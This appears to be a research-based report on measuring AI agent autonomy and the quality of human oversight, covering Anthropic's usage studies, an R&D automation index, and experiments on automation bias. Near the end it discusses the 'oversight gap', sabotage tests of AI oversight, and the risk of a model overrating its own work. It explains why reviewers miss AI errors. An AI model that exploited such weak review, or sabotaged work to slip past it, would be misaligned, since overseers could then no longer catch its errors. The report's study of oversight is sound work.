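Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify each one from its context. In 80% of the calls, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

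Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says the difference is likely because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow agents more independence.

Subtracting the 73% from 100% does not give the automation share, α, because involvement "in some way" is much broader than acting before a decision takes effect. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those showing no human involvement were nearly always right, but some showed involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. However, actual involvement could be higher if a customer's staff review the agent's work in a system that Anthropic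 cannot see.

Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs with many steps. Suppose the agent in the invoice workflow makes 4 tool calls for each of the 8,500 invoices it decides alone and 20 for each of the 1,500 doubtful ones that a clerk reviews. The reviewed invoices then account for 30,000 of 64,000 calls. Someone working from a random sample of calls would estimate that people take part in about 47% of the work, although clerks review only 15% of the invoices.

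Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or part of a test, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations. The scores may help identify kinds of work that deserve a closer look, but they are weak evidence of how often agents actually put money or patients at risk.

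### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) more directly measures how people and AI divide decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A model reads each session and lists the meaningful decisions in it. It sorts them into planning and execution decisions. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. The model then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. For example, a user who asks for a script that lists unpaid invoices and specifies that disputed ones don't count has made two planning decisions. If Claude then chooses the programming language and the file where the script goes, it has made two execution decisions.

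On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single autonomy figure would hide this split.

The public logs provide weak evidence that users do care more about plans. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interruptions came when the agent had just finished its plan and was about to start work, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

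The June study also counts the agent's actions after each instruction, which averaged around 10 and sometimes exceeded 100. The agent took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who keep control of the details therefore check in more often.

Claude took more actions per instruction for users with more expertise, but much of the raw difference seems to come from other factors. A model rated each user's command of the task on a five-point scale, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An instruction from a novice typically led to 5 actions and about 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work,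 the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over four steps, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

Experts can hand over more work without losing their influence on it, because one precise instruction may settle questions that a novice leaves open. Expert sessions were also more than twice as likely as novice sessions to reach verified success, with evidence such as passing tests. However, the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so a user may look more expert because the session went smoothly.

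### How far to trust the decision counts

Counting decisions gives trivial and serious choices equal weight, and the result depends on how finely the classifier divides the work. Suppose each invoice in the invoice workflow involves five preparatory decisions by the agent, such as identifying the supplier and matching the order, and then a final decision to pay or refuse. People make 1,500 of the 60,000 decisions, or 2.5%. If the classifier counts only final decisions, people's share is 15%. If it also weights those decisions by the money involved, people's share is 60%.

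It can also be unclear who made a decision. If Claude proposes a plan and the user replies "fine", either could be counted as the decision-maker. Under Douer and Meyer's model, a user who accepts every plan has no causal responsibility for the choice, even if a classifier attributes it to them.

Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That is good evidence that the classifiers can identify the kind of work, but it doesn't test whether they can identify who made each decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, though both models could make the same mistakes. It adds that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide a definitive check. People don't always agree on much simpler questions. When Baumann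 and colleagues had two annotators label the main purpose of 90 prompts, the annotators chose the same label for 76% of them.

For a company, the most serious limitation of the June study is probably that it leaves out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without a user present. The 70% figure therefore covers only sessions with a user present. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. It is also where people are likely to make the fewest decisions along the way.

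Short trends in such measures also deserve caution because they can reverse within months. In its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) tracked the share of "directive" conversations on its chat service, in which a user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. That share rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic thinks new product features may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

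### Review that the agent's log misses

A programmer can let an agent run without interruption and then delete half of what it wrote. The agent's log would show high autonomy, even though the programmer kept firm control of the result.

Baumann and colleagues matched session logs to the code that developers finally saved, and found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived. Developers deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it themselves. The true share is probably lower, because the data may leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely. In the April 2026 release, the share was 44.3%. The dataset has since grown from 205 to 707 code repositories, and Claude Code's share of sessions has fallen from 85% to 69%, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from better agents and how much from a different mix of projects and tools.

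The matching also gives some idea of code quality. In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code and 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing. People may use agents this way on different kinds of projects, so the difference doesn't prove that handing over the writing caused the weaknesses. The sample is also unusual because all the developers had agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

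Data on another provider's agent suggest a similar pattern. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone must accept before they join a project. For most types of change, the project was more likely to accept the agent's work if a person had intervened along the way. Developers who intervened typically went through only two rounds with the agent. Their help may have improved the code, but they may also have chosen to work on changes they already wanted to accept.

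### What a company can copy

A company can collect most of these measures from its own agents. Unlike the AI provider, it can also connect the agent's log to what happened next. Jellyfish Research did this for programming by joining Claude Code records to GitHub data. The invoice company could join its agent's log to the payment ledger, refunds and complaints from suppliers.

| What to record for each invoice | What it measures | What it leaves out |
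|---|---|---|
| When the agent worked, with waiting time recorded separately | Working time without a person | Whether a long run was difficult or merely slow |
| Whether a person acted before payment, and the amount | The automation share, by count and by value | Whether that person checked anything |
| How long the reviewer had the invoice open | Approvals too quick for a real check | How carefully a slower reviewer read |
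| Each change or interruption, with a reason | How often and why people step in | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Later refunds, reversals and complaints | Corrections made outside the agent's log | Errors that never came to light |

Recording how long each review takes is useful because an approval alone shows little about how carefully the reviewer checked the work. If a company allows 6 minutes per review but clerks approve most invoices within 20 seconds, it should suspect that the reviews are mostly a formality. A quick approval can be reasonable for a simple invoice, so the company would need to compare review times for similar invoices.

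The longest agent turns in Jellyfish's data probably produced fewer commits, or saved changes, per minute than ordinary ones. Jellyfish calls long-running agents more productive because these turns produced about 20 times as many commits, but they lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted about one minute. Jellyfish also can't tell whether a person who typed something during a turn was stopping the agent or giving it more information. A company could avoid that problem by asking the user to choose a reason.

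Decisions are easier to attribute in an invoice workflow than in programming because the same ones recur in every case. The company could list these decisions in advance (for example supplier, purchase order, amount, duplicate check and payment) and have its software record whether a person or the AI set the final value of each. It would then not need to use a model to estimate which decisions mattered, and it could weight them by the money at stake.

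## Rating tasks by how far AI does them

Processing an invoice involves the same few decisions every time, so a company can log who made each one. Research, planning and much other office work is harder to divide into standard decisions. For that work, a company can list the tasks, rate each one by how far AI does it, weight the ratings by task size, and add them up. This method doesn't need a structured log, but the result depends on who rates the tasks and which weights they choose.

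### Epoch AI's list and scale

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and their standard source is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a similar list of tasks for AI research and development (R&D), because the tasks in O\*NET are too broad to be much help there. For example, "analyse problems and find solutions that involve hardware and software", a task listed for computer research scientists, could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Several AI companies publish the share of their code that AI writes, but coding is only part of research.

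Epoch AI compiled its list of over sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things, for example, is divided into monitoring training and test runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the public service reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

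That rule would also help in other work. In the invoice workflow, the agent decides routine cases alone but only proposes decisions on doubtful ones, so "deciding whether to pay" needs a separate rating for each group.

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far it thinks current AI systems automate it:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
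| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
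| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The difference between "collaborates" and "leads" is mainly who chooses the steps and interprets the results. For example, a researcher comparing two training methods might ask an agent for a script, then a test, then a chart, and decide herself what the results mean. In that case the agent collaborates. The agent leads if she asks it for the comparison and approves the finished analysis.

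Much real work falls between these two cases. An expert may settle a dozen questions in one long opening instruction and then leave the agent alone for an hour. One rater could reasonably consider this close direction and give it a 3, while another could consider it unaided work and give it a 4. Epoch AI itself calls the ratings quite subjective and suggests that internal benchmarks could be a better basis.

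A rating of 4 is also a poor indicator of the automation share, α. At that level, a person approves the AI's output. If they do so before the output takes effect, α is 0 even though AI did nearly all the work.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research, probably in more depth than any other company. It published the result, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. It used its own models to make the ratings.

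In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher. None of it was autonomous, which would have required Claude to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

The 90% includes the 26%, which is easy to miss in some press accounts. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26% of the work and also collaborates with staff on about 90% of it. If these were separate groups, they would add up to more than 100%. Subtracting 26% from 90% leaves at least 64% of the work rated exactly 3, and less than 10% was rated lower.

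The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may be as dramatic as it looks, but if a quarter of the work moved from 3 to 4 and nothing else changed, the average rating rose by only 0.25. Most of the remaining work is just one level below "leads", so a fairly small improvement in the models could produce another large jump.

### How weights and thresholds change the total

"26% of the work" could mean 26% of tasks, hours or costs, and these three measures can differ widely. Suppose the invoice company rates five tasks in its accounts department. The hours and costs are monthly figures for each task if staff did it without AI.

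| Task | Rating | Hours | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and matching invoices | 4 | 500 | $10,000 |
| Answering routine questions from suppliers | 4 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Checking doubtful invoices | 3 | 150 | $6,000 |
| Settling disputes | 3 | 150 | $9,000 |
| Setting payment rules and limits | 1 | 100 | $13,000 |
| Total | | 1,000 | $40,000 |

AI leads 40% of the department's work by number of tasks, 60% by hours and 30% by cost. The cost figure is lowest because AI has mostly taken over cheap work. None of these weights captures a task's importance very well. For example, setting the payment rules takes only a tenth of the hours, but the rules determine what the agent may pay on its own.

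Suppose a new version of the agent is slightly better at checking doubtful invoices and settling disputes, and raters give both tasks 3.6 instead of 3.4. Rounding to whole numbers moves both ratings from 3 to 4. The share of tasks that AI leads then doubles from 40% to 80%, and the share of hours spent on tasks it leads rises from 60% to 90%. The average rounded rating, weighted by hours, rises only from 3.4 to 3.7.

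An average changes more smoothly, but it treats every step on the scale equally. The step from 4 to 5 removes a person's last chance to approve the output, which surely matters more than the step from 0 to 1, where staff start using AI for occasional lookups. A company would do better to publish the share of work at every level, along with the weights, so that readers can calculate the totals they need.

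### When the model rates its own work

Anthropic uses Claude to rate Claude's own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

The model could be biased in its own favour, but the records might mislead even a neutral rater. Agents leave a written trace of most of what they do, whereas researchers may settle the direction of a project in conversation. A rater who saw only the written records would then give AI too much credit. If staff often used Claude without mentioning it, the rater would give AI too little credit.

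If Claude had always overrated its own part by the same amount, the index would be too high, but the rise since February would still be real. The bias could change, however, whenever a company switched to a newer model for the ratings. The company could check for this by having the new model rate the old records again and seeing whether the earlier figures change.

People could also rate a random sample, even a small one, without seeing the model's ratings. If they rated 26 of 100 pieces of work as "leads", the true share by their standards would probably be between 17% and 35%. That would be enough to confirm a large rise from 1%, but not to tell 26% from 20%.

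Outside checks would be more convincing still. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and wants them to monitor measures such as this index. For now, outsiders have little to compare the index with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

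### When AI changes the work

The share of work done by AI also depends on what counts as the total, which AI changes. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this share a relatively useless measure because a company that has AI takes on different work.

The effect can go in either direction. Suppose the invoice company's agent starts writing a monthly profile of every supplier, a task staff never had time for, and few people read the profiles. If the profiles would have taken staff 500 hours, the share of hours that AI leads rises from 60% to 73%, even though people do the same work as before.

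If the company instead weights tasks by the hours staff currently spend on them, automation can make the share fall. Suppose the agent cuts the staff time for reading and matching invoices from 500 hours to 20, and the other tasks take as long as before. AI-led tasks then account for 120 of 520 hours, or 23%. The ratings are the same as in the table, but the task that AI has taken over most completely now counts for only 20 hours.

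Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem, because people change what they buy as prices change. One solution is to track the price of a fixed basket of goods. A company could keep the same tasks and weights for a year or two and publish that figure next to one based on its current work. If the two figures diverged, readers would know that the mix of work had changed.

However, a fixed list of tasks eventually goes out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key findings, which AI systems doing research might not need to do if they could communicate in other ways. It also warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, so a list of human tasks would miss what mattered. These problems are more serious for comparisons over many years than for one between February and August.

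The share of work that AI does is also not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the hours instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, a project whose tasks followed one after another would finish only 1.35 times as fast. AI may speed up some of the remaining work too, but people can slow it down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

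Speed needs separate evidence, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to provide. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This neither confirms nor contradicts the 26%, since more staff or computing power can also speed up development. The finding is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

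### What "supervises" leaves out

Work gets a 4 whether the supervisor checks every step or approves the result without reading it, so the index can't show whether supervision kept up as Claude took over more work. Anthropic published separate figures on how it monitors its agents.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for oversight, which requires people to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Someone who approves an analysis they can't follow doesn't meet that standard. The paper's main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

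More automation could widen this gap if AI produces work faster than people can review it, or if researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap, because researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review, and AI systems leave more detailed records than people do. The gap could therefore widen or narrow as the share that AI leads rises.

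Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to use together, since they think none is good enough alone. Five come from experiments, such as telling an AI system to sabotage research in a test environment and counting how often the company's oversight catches it. Two come from staff surveys, including one on how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions such as which models to train or release. The other seven come from a company's operations and organisation, including how many researchers it has, how they spend their time, and which actions AI systems may take with or without approval.

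Some of these are easy to collect but indirect. The capital share, for example, is spending on computing as a percentage of all R&D spending, and a rise could indicate automation. An equivalent for the invoice workflow would be the agent's share of the monthly cost, which doubles from 9% to 18% if α rises from 0.85 to 0.95. It doubles because the company needs less staff time, even though it spends no more on the agent. But the share would also rise if the AI provider raised its prices.

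The most direct measure of the quality of supervision is the proportion of AI-generated outputs that have defects, broken down by how much oversight they received. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take companies more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. It is most useful for comparing similar cases that received different amounts of oversight. In the invoice workflow, the error rate is 10% after review and 2% without it, but review isn't causing the extra errors. Reviewers get the doubtful invoices and halve the errors among them.

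Counting how often people step in is simpler. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A figure like this is useful alongside a rating of "leads" because it shows how often the supervisor had to act. But the tasks without an intervention may include some that nobody watched closely, and counting only successes leaves out failures that a more attentive supervisor might have prevented.

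## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

When a supervisor never steps in, the AI system may be making good decisions or the supervisor may be missing bad ones, and company records rarely show which. Experiments can show this because the researchers know the right answer to every case and can choose which ones the AI gets wrong. Researchers can also test people and AI separately to find out whether either does better alone than the two do together.

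### Does adding a person improve decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

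The size of each difference is given as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, which is a medium to large effect. They scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two, a small effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 lower. This second comparison varied with the task and with who was better at it:

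| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing a text | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Reviewing invoices is a decision task, so it is in the less promising group.

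Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain both results, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it directly.

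Review can also fail when the AI is already good, because reviewers may add almost as many errors as they remove. In the invoice workflow, the agent gets 170 of its 8,500 automated decisions wrong. If clerks reviewed all of these invoices, caught half of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions, they would remove 85 errors and add 83, and the work would take 850 hours a month. On the 1,500 doubtful invoices, where the agent is wrong 20% of the time, clerks working at the same rates would remove 150 errors and add only 12.

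The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about any particular workplace than about the average experiment. Results varied greatly between experiments, and researchers may have studied arrangements that companies would never use. The standard is also slightly too high when people and AI perform about equally well, because Vaccaro and colleagues identify the better one after seeing the scores, and some of its lead may be luck. To make this comparison, a company would have to let clerks decide a sample of invoices without seeing the agent's proposals.

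Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. AI agents did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models tested were probably out of date by the time it ran.

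### Accepting wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists for it. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

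| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the AI system was invented, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the opening run of correct suggestions served to make it credible. A real system's errors might also be easier or harder to notice than errors that researchers choose.

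*Automation bias in action*, a later study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI product and its actual mistakes. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first assessed mammograms alone, then with the AI six weeks later. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, the test set contained 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader detected 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI.

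Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. With the AI, readers also correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%). Both changes could happen if readers became less inclined to call women back in the second round. The eye-tracking data fit automation bias, since readers fixated less on cases where the AI had missed a cancer, but the difference was small (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47).

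Experience seems to protect people somewhat from AI errors, though the studies disagree on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI falsely marked one, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

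People show the same tendency with language models, which can handle far more kinds of question. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one group of participants saw a model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones somewhat, but not well. This is worrying for companies that send low-confidence cases to a person, because those are the cases where they most need independent judgment.

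People who work with several AI agents at once may notice even fewer mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded errors in three laboratory experiments run by a team of AI agents and a human. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the lead agent. Nobody asked the human to review every piece of work, and other agents were also looking for errors, so these percentages are not quite catch rates. The human was most useful for problems that required scientific judgment or were visible in a chart, while agents often found problems in code and logs.

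### Rejecting good suggestions

Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. A study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, found this among people whom companies might appoint as overseers (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. In each of 12 rounds, they chose between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

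One group decided without AI. A second group saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Most participants would have earned more money by following either system completely. But even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

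Although participants often disagreed with the AI, they didn't filter out the discrimination, and they followed the generic system as often as the fair one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender gap with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic system. Even a weak influence can shift the overall result if it always favours the same group.

The experiment paid the professionals for the applicants' performance rather than for fairness, so they were not necessarily failing at their task. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An employer that wants reviewers to prevent discrimination would therefore have to tell them so and reward them for it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which participants followed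 a simulated AI's racial bias more closely, so low reliance on AI is not universal, even in recruitment.

Reviewers can accept incorrect AI advice or reject correct advice, and which mistake is more common depends on the setting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment with 373 people, participants wrongly dismissed accusations that an AI system made with confidence. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers trust the AI too much, or that training them to be more sceptical would help.

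### Why rare errors are easier to miss

AI errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in a well-run workflow. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 30% of the cases in the main set. A clerk checking invoices where one in a hundred has a mistake faces a harder task, partly for statistical reasons.

Suppose an unfamiliar bank account appears on 80% of invoices that the agent gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. If 300 of 1,500 proposals are wrong, the clerk sees an unfamiliar account on 240 wrong proposals and 120 right ones, so two-thirds of the proposals with unfamiliar accounts are wrong. If only 15 proposals are wrong, the same percentages mean the clerk sees an unfamiliar account on 12 wrong proposals and about 149 right ones. A clerk who checks every unfamiliar account will then find no error about 12 times out of 13, and may reasonably stop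 checking.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Boredom can add to it, and so can the habit of approving proposals after a long run of good ones. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, designed a study with this problem in mind. They used a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening, so a radiologist's performance on such a set may not reliably predict performance at work.

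Improving an agent can therefore make its reviewers less effective. If the share of wrong proposals fell from 20% to 2%, and the reviewers' catch rate fell from 50% to 20% as a result, the number of errors getting past review would fall from 150 a month to 24. The company would still be much better off, but it could no longer assume that review removes half of the errors.

### Explanations, delays and deciding first

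People often propose that AI systems explain their suggestions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more with AI when it gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments. The finding is also about average performance, which can rise even if people catch no more of the AI's errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, less experienced readers of breast images benefited more from explanations.

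The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a useful test because participants could see the generic system's grade for each characteristic, including the points an applicant gained for being a man. The researchers had also warned them that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced their choices. Warnings can fail in medicine too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite being told that the system was unreliable.

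A forced delay keeps the approval button inactive for a set time. It prevents the quickest approvals, but it doesn't give clerks new information or a reason to look for it. A 30-second delay on 1,500 invoices would take up 12.5 hours a month if clerks simply waited. Longer reviews also don't ensure that people look in the right place. In the eye-tracking study, readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none, so the AI led them to spend longer on images it had marked, while the cancers it missed were elsewhere. A company could test a delay by applying it to a random half of reviews and comparing the catch rates.

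There is a clearer reason to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, since this prevents simple copying, but they can still change their minds afterwards. All participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* answered first, and the rate of automation bias was still 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low compared with those in the mammography experiments, but this can't be attributed to answering first, because the tasks were too different and the experiment had no group that saw the advice first. Participants erred more often by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, so deciding first might even make people stick to their own answers.

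It also takes more time, since the clerk must work out each decision from scratch. The extra time may be acceptable for a random sample of invoices, which would give the company a record of what clerks decide alone and how often the agent's proposal then improves or worsens their decisions.

Making corrections easier may be an inexpensive way to improve human review of AI decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Many approval screens let reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but require a written reason to refuse it. Choosing a reason from a short list would take less effort.

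The other option is to divide the task between the person and the AI instead of having the person redo all of it. Clerks could, for example, telephone suppliers about changed bank details while the agent checks the arithmetic. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, relative to the better of the two alone, than experiments that didn't. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern of gaining only when the model was right. The evidence is promising, but it is thin because the *AutoAnalysis* result is another exploratory comparison and only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance.

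### Why the override rate is misleading

Most companies can't see the catch rate, but they can easily count how often reviewers change a proposal. In the invoice workflow, this override rate is 10%, because reviewers change 150 of 1,500 proposals. The catch rate is 50%, because 300 proposals were wrong. The same override rate could also come from much better or much worse review:

| | Wrong proposals | Proposals changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Catch rate | Errors left |
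|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice workflow | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 50% | 150 |
| Reviewers change proposals at random | 300 | 150 | 30 | 120 | 10% | 390 |
| Better agent, perfect reviewers | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Reviewers who change proposals at random leave more errors than if nobody had reviewed them, yet their override rate looks identical.

The relation between the two rates is

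override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change. In the invoice workflow, this is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10. A company that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Even if it learns e from an audit, it still can't separate good corrections from bad ones.

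A falling override rate may therefore mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that reviewers have stopped checking. A rising rate may mean more careful review, a worse agent or a new clerk who distrusts software. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study went against the AI's grades often enough to look like very active overseers, but they did not prevent the discrimination.

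### Planting known errors

A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting proposals it knows are wrong among those reviewers normally see. For example, it could copy a paid invoice, change the reference number and attach a recommendation to pay. The clerk should know that tests take place but not which invoices are tests. The payment system must also recognise the test invoices and hold the money if the clerk approves one.

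The number of tests depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin of error. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, n is about 96. If reviewers caught 48 of 96 planted errors, the company could estimate the catch rate at between 40% and 60%. A margin of five points would take about 384 tests.

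If four clerks share the 96 tests equally, each clerk's rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to rank them fairly. If the company runs 96 tests before changing the approval screen and 96 after, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the company could miss a modest improvement.

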